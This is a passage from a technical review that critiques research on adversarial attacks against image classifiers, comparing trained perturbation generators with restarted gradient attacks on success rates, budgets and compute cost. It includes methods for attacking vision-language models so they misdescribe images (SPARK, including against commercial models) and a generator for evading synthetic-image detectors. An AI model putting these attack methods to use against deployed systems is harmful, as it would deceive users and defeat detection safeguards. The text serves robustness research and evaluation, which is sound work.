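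The published weights make this a serious concern. If the codes are standard normal, two codes of 16 numbers are about 5.6 apart on average. Distance between two attacked maps then has a weight of about 1,000/5.6, or 180, while distance from the clean map has a weight of only 10. Setting the diversity weight to 0 therefore removes most of the pressure to disrupt attention along with the pressure to vary. The experiments lack a control generator with no diversity loss and a much larger attention weight.

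Another experiment changed what the diversity loss compares. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, the success rates on the unseen ensemble were:

| Diversity loss compares | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 74.8% |
| Internal features | 82.5% |
| Attention maps | 85.9% |

ADA did exactly as well as FIA when its diversity loss compared pixels, so its whole lead depended on comparing attention maps instead. This fits the earlier argument that a generator can vary pixels the classifier ignores. It also fits the disruption explanation, because a pixel-based loss no longer pushes the attention maps away from the clean image's map. Pixel distances and attention-map distances also have different scales, so a weight of 1,000 might suit one much better than the other, and Kim and colleagues don't describe retuning it.

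Channel normalisation had a smaller effect, raising success from 82.9% to 85.9%. The paper attributes this to more varied perturbations but doesn't measure how varied the outputs are with and without normalisation. A gallery shows one photograph whose attacked versions get several different labels, but the paper has no diversity measure for the whole test set.

The choice of weights may also inflate ADA's results. Kim and colleagues judged the weights by success on the unseen classifiers, and they mention no separate set of classifiers or images for tuning. An attacker without access to the target couldn't choose the weights this way. The baselines used the settings recommended in their own papers.

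### Robustness against attacks on another classifier

To support the claim that ADA's perturbations are diverse, Kim and colleagues also used them for adversarial training. They trained Inception-v3 on Caltech101, which has 8,681 photographs in 101 classes, and held out 1,349 photographs for testing. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Attack used in training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
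|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.85 | 35.51 | 2.59 |
| FGSM | 79.24 | 82.25 | 83.99 |
| PGD | 85.84 | 84.73 | 85.54 |
| ADA without diversity loss | 89.18 | 80.80 | 86.66 |
| ADA with diversity loss | 90.88 | 85.92 | 89.25 |

The attacks in this test came from the undefended classifier in the first row, so the other rows measure how well those attacks transfer to a defended classifier. The last row seems to show a clear advantage for diversity, but only against these transferred attacks. Measuring robust accuracy requires attacks that use the defended classifier's own gradients, which would very probably lower every score.

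The FGSM-trained classifier, for example, classified 83.99% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 79.24% without any attack. Its accuracy under PGD is therefore a poor measure of its robustness.

Accuracy under PGD was 2.59 points higher with the diversity loss (89.25% versus 86.66%), but much of that gain also appeared on clean images, where accuracy was 1.70 points higher. The diversity loss may have made ADA's images better training data, perhaps by acting as data augmentation, so the experiment can't establish that the loss made the classifier harder to attack.

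### A generator trained without labels

OMG-ATTACK also uses random noise and a diversity loss to attack unseen models. Bar Tal and colleagues train it without labels by comparing images' representations in the surrogate's second-to-last layer. The diversity loss described earlier separates two attacked versions of the same image, and other terms separate each version from the clean image. A discriminator pushes the attacked images to resemble real ones, on the theory that attacks transfer better when they depend more on the data than on one classifier.

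The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed on classifiers the generator had not trained against. VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack that uses momentum and corrects for unstable gradients, was the best of the five baselines on each of these classifiers. The last two columns give the percentages for the surrogates.

| Data and unseen target | OMG-ATTACK | VMI-FGSM | OMG-ATTACK, surrogate | VMI-FGSM, surrogate |
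|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first small network | 99.29 | 84.15 | 99.37 | 99.87 |
| Digits, second small network | 99.56 | 90.27 | 99.37 | 99.87 |
| Digits, ResNet-18 | 89.65 | 73.60 | 99.37 | 99.87 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 58.89 | 11.76 | 67.48 | 33.91 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 48.33 | 54.20 | 46.97 | 93.89 |
| Birds, WideResNet-50 | 46.84 | 46.02 | 46.97 | 93.89 |

OMG-ATTACK was almost as effective against another bird classifier as against its surrogate, whereas VMI-FGSM lost 40 points or more. This is good evidence that OMG-ATTACK's perturbations are not specific to the surrogate. In absolute terms, however, it was no better than VMI-FGSM on birds, and its large advantages were on digits and traffic signs.

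Those wins may be due to larger perturbations. Both attacks had the same nominal budget b, but b was the largest change to any pixel value for VMI-FGSM and the average absolute change for OMG-ATTACK. The average absolute change can't exceed the root mean square change, which can't exceed the largest change. So before clipping to valid pixel values, all three measures are at least b for OMG-ATTACK and at most b for VMI-FGSM.

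Bar Tal and colleagues report that the methods differed by less than 10% in average squared change. They acknowledge that the comparison may not be balanced and that people can notice some of the changes to digits. The traffic-sign results give more reason to suspect an imbalance, since OMG-ATTACK changed twice as many predictions as VMI-FGSM even on the surrogate, where a gradient attack should have the advantage.

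OMG-ATTACK also changed more predictions than the best baselines when the classifiers were trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples: 99.33% against 8.41% on digits, 64.58% against 17.65% on traffic signs, and 38.94% against 25.43% on birds. The same difference in budgets applies, and training on FGSM examples made for a fixed classifier is a weak defence. No experiment tests OMG-ATTACK without the comparison between the two attacked versions, so the contribution of diversity is unknown.

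### Learning where to search

A tester who can query the target can adjust a distribution of perturbations according to the target's responses, instead of hoping that one draw transfers. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) does this with a separate Gaussian for each image. A fixed function turns each draw into an image and projects it into the norm ball. The attack then moves the Gaussian's mean μ to lower the average of a loss that reaches 0 when the target errs.

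Like Huang and Zhang's search, the attack estimates which way to move from the target's losses on random draws. It first rescales the losses for the draws μ + σr₁, …, μ + σr_b to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where each rᵢ is standard normal noise. Calling the rescaled losses ℓᵢ, the update is

μ ← μ − (η / bσ) · Σ ℓᵢrᵢ

Suppose there is one dimension and two draws, r = 1 with a loss of 0.4 and r = −1 with a loss of 0.6. The rescaled losses are −1 and 1. With the published settings of η = 0.008 and σ = 0.1, the mean moves up by 0.08, towards the draw with the lower loss.

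The gradient is hard to estimate because there are so many directions to search. If the loss is roughly linear and μ has d entries, the direction estimated from b draws has a cosine similarity of about √(b/(b + d)) with the true gradient. With NATTACK's 300 draws per step, the similarity would be only 0.04 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. For its ImageNet attacks, NATTACK instead searches over patterns of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges them, which raises the similarity to 0.30 among the patterns it can produce. However, it can then no longer try fine detail, and Huang and Zhang found that compression alone doesn't always save queries.

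A good starting point also reduces the number of queries. Li and colleagues run the attack on many training images, then train a network to predict a starting mean for a new image. With a good start, the attack often needs fewer than 100 steps. Each step uses 300 draws, so this is still up to 30,000 queries, compared with 180,000 for the maximum of 600 steps.

They point out that the finished distribution can produce unlimited adversarial examples. But the attack learns only the mean and chooses the noise level by searching over a few values, so the examples are one learned pattern with added noise. They are enough to find an error but provide little evidence of how many different errors exist. They also found that most examples that fooled one defended classifier failed against the others, so for defended targets, adapting to the target's responses may matter more than generating varied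 examples on a surrogate.

*AdvFlow* (2020) runs almost the same search in the latent space of a normalising flow, a reversible network that transforms random noise into data. The flow is already trained to generate ordinary images. The attack maps the clean image to its latent code, searches for a shift of that code, and maps the result back before projecting it into the allowed set. A reversible network needs as many latent numbers as pixel values, so working in latent space doesn't shrink the search, but it does favour changes that resemble natural variation in images. The attack outputs a single adversarial image, computed from the mean shift.

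In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) train a flow on surrogate models to turn Gaussian noise into perturbations for a given image. Their method, CG-Attack, keeps the flow's mapping for a new target and uses queries to adjust only the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation. The mapping carries over what the surrogates have in common with the target, and adjusting the Gaussian can correct for differences. Because the distribution isn't conditioned on class labels, the surrogates and target needn't share a set of classes. Feng and colleagues report higher success rates with fewer queries than several earlier attacks.

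### What an exact density adds

A flow also has a density that one can compute, which most noise-fed generators lack. If a reversible network g turns noise z into a perturbation δ, then for a given image x

log p(δ | x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂δ|

This extends the earlier calculation for tanh to many dimensions. The determinant measures how much the network squeezes or stretches space near δ. One can then estimate the entropy directly, without the second network that Dong and colleagues trained to recover the code. Because the flow has one random number for every pixel value, its outputs fill the whole space and the entropy isn't minus infinity.

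An exact density makes a different training objective possible as well. Feng and colleagues define a target density proportional to exp(−λ · loss) inside the norm ball, much like the optimal density p* in adversarial distributional training. Their loss is 0 for every perturbation that fools the surrogate, however confidently, so all successful attacks have equal density. They then train the flow to minimise

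KL(p* ‖ p) = average over p* of log( p*(δ)/p(δ) )

Dong and colleagues' objective minimises KL(p ‖ p*), the reverse of Feng and colleagues' KL(p* ‖ p), and the order affects whether the generator can collapse. Suppose p* divides its probability equally between attacks A and B, and the generator, whose distribution is p, only outputs A. KL(p ‖ p*) is then log 2, or about 0.69, so training may settle on A alone if B is hard to learn. KL(p* ‖ p) is infinite, because p gives B no probability and p* gives it one half. In principle, then, Feng and colleagues' objective prevents a generator from dropping a whole kind of attack.

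In practice the protection is weaker. To save the computation of generating adversarial examples, Feng and colleagues estimate the objective from perturbations drawn at random in the norm ball. Random perturbations rarely fool a classifier, as Szegedy and colleagues' noise tests showed, so the flow may be trained on few or no examples of B. Clipping the flow's output also changes the density, because many different outputs then land on the same boundary point. Even a precisely computed entropy can be high because of noise around a single attack.

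### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have moved towards large pretrained image models and better transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. None of the three examples below reports a diversity measure, and two don't reliably enforce their pixel limit.

*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JAD, which trains a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. Like ADA, JAD uses attention maps, but it combines those of a convolutional network and a transformer so that the perturbations concentrate on regions important to both. During an attack, it uses randomness to search for a strong example, sampling several candidates at each step and keeping only the most damaging, and it returns a single image.

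JAD's results on ImageNet are impressive, with success rates above 95% on all six targets and an average of 3.29 queries on ResNet-50. The stated limit is 16/255, but JAD applies it to the latent variables before a decoder turns them into pixels. The decoder can enlarge or shrink the change, so the final image may exceed the limit. The description of the search is also inconsistent. In the main text, JAD queries the target about every candidate at each of up to 50 steps. The listed algorithm uses surrogates for much of that work, which fits the low query counts better.

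The generator in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes an image but no random code, so it has only one output per image. It attacks pretrained encoders, which turn images into features that classifiers use, and tries to give every attacked image the same features as one chosen picture. Lei and colleagues clip the perturbation to a limit ε but don't state its value. A generator trained against one encoder made between 3.61% and 99.87% of images land in the chosen class when tested on other encoders, even though all the encoders had the same architecture and training images. The average over unseen encoders ranged from 56% to 81%, depending on the encoder used for training.

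In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode each image with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, and optimise the latent code against a surrogate model. They train no generator of their own. The attack resizes and crops the image at random during the search but returns only one adversarial example per image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached an average success rate of 89.9% over nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, compared with 83.4% for the best baseline.

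The attack by Shaar and colleagues enforces its limit of 16/255 only through a penalty in the loss, and the reported peak signal-to-noise ratios show that it exceeds the limit. This measure of image quality falls as the root-mean-square change grows, and it can't be below 24.05 decibels if no pixel value changes by more than 16/255. The paper reports averages of 22.26 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 18.75 with VGG-16, which correspond to typical changes of about 20/255 and 29/255. VGG-16 also gives the highest success rate, 98.4%.

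Changing the nominal limit from 4/255 to 32/255 left the average success rate between 89.5% and 89.9%, so the penalty hardly restrained the attack. The attack could not have stayed within 4/255, because encoding and decoding an image without attacking it already gives a score of 25.98 decibels, and any change within 4/255 would score at least 36.

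## Is a trained generator better than restarting an ordinary attack?

The simplest way to get many perturbations for one image is to run PGD repeatedly, each time from a new random point in the norm ball. These random restarts need no trained network, and they work on any classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute. A generator is worth training only if it is stronger, more varied or needs less computation. The published comparisons support only the claim that it needs less computation, and only for attackers who need many perturbations.

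### Distance and strength

Dong and colleagues measured the average distances given earlier, 1.95 for their learned Gaussian and 1.56 for PGD restarts, on 100 test images and an undefended classifier. They don't state the dataset or the limit for these figures, but they refer in the same passage to results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, so those are very probably the settings. At that limit, both distances lie between those for uniform noise and random corners.

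If every perturbation were as long as one at a corner, 1.74, the distances would correspond to cosine similarities of 0.60 for PGD and 0.37 for the Gaussian. But Dong and colleagues don't report the lengths, and the difference could come from length alone. If PGD's perturbations were only 1.40 long, their similarity would be 0.38, almost the same as the Gaussian's.

The figure of 1.95 also comes from the Gaussian fitted to each image, not from a trained generator.

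The tests of strength include the two generator networks. The table shows their results alongside those for ordinary attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first row gives the number of gradient computations per image, and the other rows give the classifiers' accuracy, in per cent, after each attack.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Gaussian fitted to each image | Network predicting the Gaussian | Noise-fed generator |
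|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient computations* | 1 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Undefended | 12.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.24 | 9.83 |
| Trained with PGD | 58.30 | 50.03 | 49.40 | 49.97 | 50.46 | 50.36 |
| Trained with the fitted Gaussian | 60.41 | 52.18 | 51.69 | 51.96 | 52.71 | 52.82 |
| Trained with the predicting network | 62.42 | 51.95 | 51.26 | 51.62 | 52.85 | 52.72 |
| Trained with the noise-fed generator | 64.89 | 52.28 | 51.23 | 51.46 | 52.76 | 52.48 |

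The fitted Gaussian was slightly stronger than 20-step PGD on all four defended classifiers, but it used ten times as many gradients. PGD with 100 steps used half as many gradients as the Gaussian and was stronger on all four.

On defended classifiers, the generator networks came within a point of 20-step PGD with only two gradient computations per image. On the undefended classifier, they did only slightly better than FGSM and failed on more than 9% of images, while PGD failed on none. A likely reason is that adversarial training smooths the loss around an image, so two gradients are enough to predict most of it. On an undefended classifier, the gradient changes more from place to place, so PGD benefits from recomputing it at every step.

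These results appear to use one draw per image, so further draws might close some of the gap. If failures were independent from draw to draw, two draws would leave about 1% of images correctly classified. Failures are probably far from independent, because some images are harder to attack than others. Giving both methods the same number of tries on the same images would settle this, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

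### Starting from different outputs

Random restarts have a weakness of their own. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that a classifier gives nearly the same output at every random start, so the runs that follow tend to resemble one another. Their remedy, output diversified sampling, chooses starting points at which the outputs differ:

1. Pick a random point in the norm ball.
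2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the classifier's raw scores.
3. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum of the scores with respect to the pixels. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, then project back into the ball.
4. Repeat step 3 once with the same weights.
5. Run PGD from the resulting point. For the next restart, draw new weights.

Suppose a linear classifier labels two-pixel images, and the gradients of its scores are (1, 1) for cat, (−2, 1) for dog and (1, −2) for car. With weights of −0.5, 0.8 and −0.1, the gradient of the weighted sum is (−2.2, 0.5), so PGD's starting point moves to the corner (−ε, ε), which raises the dog score by 3ε and lowers the car score by the same amount. With weights of −0.3, −0.2 and 0.9, the gradient is (1.0, −2.3), so the starting point moves to the opposite corner, which raises the car score and lowers the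 dog score. PGD then begins one run near each of the wrong labels, dog and car.

The random weights serve as a latent code, and the classifier's own gradient replaces the trained network. Each start requires two gradient computations. Dong and colleagues' networks also require two, but can reuse the results for every draw on the same image.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the average distance between the raw scores at two starts was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform starts. Two steps of ordinary PGD raised the uniform-start distance only to 0.43. The method optimizes directly for large differences in output, so the measurement mainly confirms that it works as designed.

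The effect on accuracy is better evidence. Tashiro and colleagues gave each method 20 restarts and shortened their own PGD runs by two steps to keep the computation equal. Compared with ordinary restarts, their method lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, their 20 runs of 20 steps (400 gradient computations per image) also slightly outperformed a carefully tuned PGD attack with 180 runs of 1,000 steps (180,000 computations), which left accuracy at 44.51%.

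The gain seems to come from variety among the starts. Tashiro and colleagues found that their first restart was sometimes worse than a uniform one, because random weights can favour the true label. The advantage appeared with more restarts, as at least one of them found a useful direction.

A later attack, Adaptive AutoAttack, replaces the random weights with output directions from earlier perturbations that succeeded, according to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

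The method also helps against a target whose gradients are hidden, if the attacker computes the directions on surrogate models. With four surrogates, a query-based attack on ImageNet needed an average of 242 queries instead of 909. The surrogates have to be trained, since networks with random weights produced no variety on the target. When Tashiro and colleagues started a similar query-based attack from images made by a strong transfer attack, it performed about as well as Huang and Zhang's search through a trained generator's codes.

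### How much restarts add

Ordinary restarts often add little. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six published defences with one PGD run, with 20 uniform restarts, and with 20 restarts from diversified starting points. The uniform restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points compared with the single run. The diversified restarts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points, and the defence that had ranked third fell to last as its accuracy dropped from 56.49% to 39.52%.

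Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found even smaller gains from ordinary restarts. They gave PGD up to 500 steps per image on seven defended classifiers. Using the leftover steps for new random starts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and on two classifiers accuracy was very slightly higher.

Restarts can still raise an attack's success rate without changing how models compare. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts made PGD more successful on every dataset tested but left the difference between two types of model unchanged.

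A search that varies its own path may not need restarts. Yamamura and colleagues found that the conjugate gradient attack had almost the same success rate with one run of 500 steps as with five runs of 100. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* describes this as an advantage over output diversified sampling, which relies on several restarts.

### Counting the cost

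To produce k perturbations for each of N images, PGD with T steps per run needs N · k · T gradient computations. A generator needs one pass per perturbation, plus its training. If one gradient computation is the unit of cost, the total for the generator is

C + N · (s + k · g)

Here C is the cost of training, s the cost of preparing the inputs for each image, and g the cost of one pass through the generator. The generator becomes cheaper once the number of images exceeds

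N* = C / ( k(T − g) − s )

This holds if the bottom of the fraction is positive. Otherwise the generator never recovers its training cost.

A generator pass can take a lot of computation. Based on the layer sizes Dong and colleagues list, their noise-fed generator performs about 13 billion multiplications per pass, compared with about 5 billion for a forward pass through the wide ResNet it attacks. If computing a gradient takes as much computation as two forward passes, g is about 1.3. Their generator also needs two gradients per image, so s is 2.

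We assume that training makes 20 passes through 50,000 images and uses 7 units of compute per image in each pass: 2 for the input gradients, 1 for the classifier's gradient on the attacked image, and 4 for running the generator forwards and backwards. C is then 7 million. The table compares the generator with 20-step PGD runs.

| Perturbations per image | Cost per image, restarts | Cost per image, generator | Images needed to break even |
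|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.3 | about 419,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 15 | about 38,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 132 | about 3,700 |

Producing ten perturbations for each of 10,000 test images would take 2 million units with restarts and 7.15 million with the generator. For a million images, restarts would take 200 million units and the generator 22 million.

PGD often needs fewer steps than this count includes. Doldo and colleagues found that half of the images they attacked on an undefended ImageNet classifier needed at most three steps, so an attacker who stops at the first success skips most of the budgeted steps. If PGD takes three steps on average, ten perturbations take 30 units per image, and the break-even point rises to about 467,000 images. For one perturbation per image, PGD uses 3 units and the generator uses 3.3, so the generator never breaks even.

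Most attacks on defended classifiers fail, and standard PGD runs all its allowed steps each time it fails. Doldo and colleagues noticed that PGD's fixed step size often makes it cycle. A pixel at the limit may move inwards, then move out again and return to exactly the same value after projection. Once the whole perturbation repeats, every later step will repeat too, so the attack can stop without changing the result. Across 12 defended classifiers with a maximum of 1,000 steps, stopping at success or at a cycle cut the average to between 24 and 522 steps per image.

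A generator can compare better in measured time than in these examples, because some models' gradients are slow to compute. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) describes a generator that helps AI-made images evade detectors. Training took less than 2.5 hours on average, and the generator was between 28 and 1,195 times faster per image than one gradient attack, depending on the detector. Even at the 28-fold speed-up, the generator would make up for 2.5 hours of training after about 156 images if the gradient attack took a minute per image, or about 9,300 if it took a second. According to the paper, a gradient attack can be preferable for small batches on detectors whose gradients are quick to compute.

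The formula counts perturbations as if all were equally good and equally different. If a generator has collapsed, a hundred draws from it are about as useful as one. The perturbations can also be lower in quality. *GENADA* (2026), which trains a generator to attack time-series classifiers, includes a theorem that attributes the gap in quality to the generator's approximation error and the optimisation error that remains after training.

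### When the classifier changes

Retraining the classifier moves the regions of high loss. PGD adapts because it computes new gradients every time, but a generator's weights still encode the old classifier's faults. Suppose the old and new losses are both linear and equally sensitive to every pixel. The best attack on the old classifier follows the signs of its gradient. If 40% of those signs are reversed in the new gradient, the old attack's changes to 60% of the pixels raise the new loss and its changes to the other 40% lower it, so the attack achieves only 20% of the best possible rise, and none if half the signs are reversed.

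Real classifiers can differ this much even when they share a design. Baluja and Fischer's attack networks mostly failed on a second classifier that differed only in its initial weights. Feeding the generator the new classifier's gradients should help it adapt, but Dong and colleagues still retrained their gradient-fed networks for every defence they attacked. A tester who compares five defences therefore has to train the generator five times, and each defence has its own break-even point.

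### Generators that supply the starting point

If a generator only provides the starting point for a gradient attack, its output doesn't have to match the target so closely, because the attack can correct the generator's errors. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. The attacker has a source image and a target image, and wants the model to describe the source as if it were the target. Gradient attacks do this by making several surrogate encoders produce similar outputs for the two images, and they usually start from random noise.

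Their generator, SPARK, also starts from a random perturbation. It applies the same network four times. Each pass adds a correction to a raw output, and a scaled tanh keeps the resulting perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit. Training used 50,400 image pairs and rewarded a good result after every pass. After the fourth pass, an existing gradient attack continues from the final perturbation.

The strongest of three gradient attacks succeeded on 63.4% of image pairs after 50 steps from SPARK's output, and on 61.6% after 300 steps from a random start. When every attack ran for its usual number of steps, starting from SPARK's output raised the three success rates by 7.4, 11.4 and 15.3 points, averaged over six models that neither the generator nor the attacks had used. SPARK alone reached a success rate of 54.9%, higher than that of one gradient attack that used about a hundred times as much computation.

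Shahgir and colleagues also used SPARK, without retraining it, to provide starting points for a version of the strongest attack that used five surrogate encoders instead of the three SPARK was trained with. Starting from SPARK's outputs raised success on three leading commercial models by 4.4 points. This is the best evidence that a trained generator can still be useful after the surrogates change, at least as a source of starting points.

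SPARK's advantage probably comes from better starts rather than more varied ones. Its loss rewards only similarity to the target image, so the four passes could turn different random perturbations into nearly the same result. A generator with a diversity loss could supply several learned starts for the same image, which would combine SPARK's approach with Tashiro and colleagues' method.

### Choosing by purpose

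Diversified restarts are better than a trained generator for measuring worst-case robustness. The tester wants to find the lowest accuracy that any attack can produce, and the test set is usually too small to justify training a generator. A generator could still be useful alongside a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack if it succeeds on images where the others fail. Dong and colleagues report only the overall accuracy under each attack, so their results don't show whether their generators do this.

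A generator is more attractive to someone who needs many perturbations for a fixed classifier, especially if gradients are unavailable or take a lot of compute at the time of the attack. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new alternative even for this case. It estimates the gradient from the classifier's internal activations with a linear regression, which avoids the backward pass. The method recovered much of FGSM's success while producing examples more than six times as fast. The regression is much simpler than a generator, but it predicts a single gradient for each input and isn't designed to produce variety.

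The classifier's constant changes are less of a problem for a generator during adversarial training, because each update is small and the generator can learn alongside the classifier. In this setting, Dong and colleagues' two networks reduced training time without reducing robustness.
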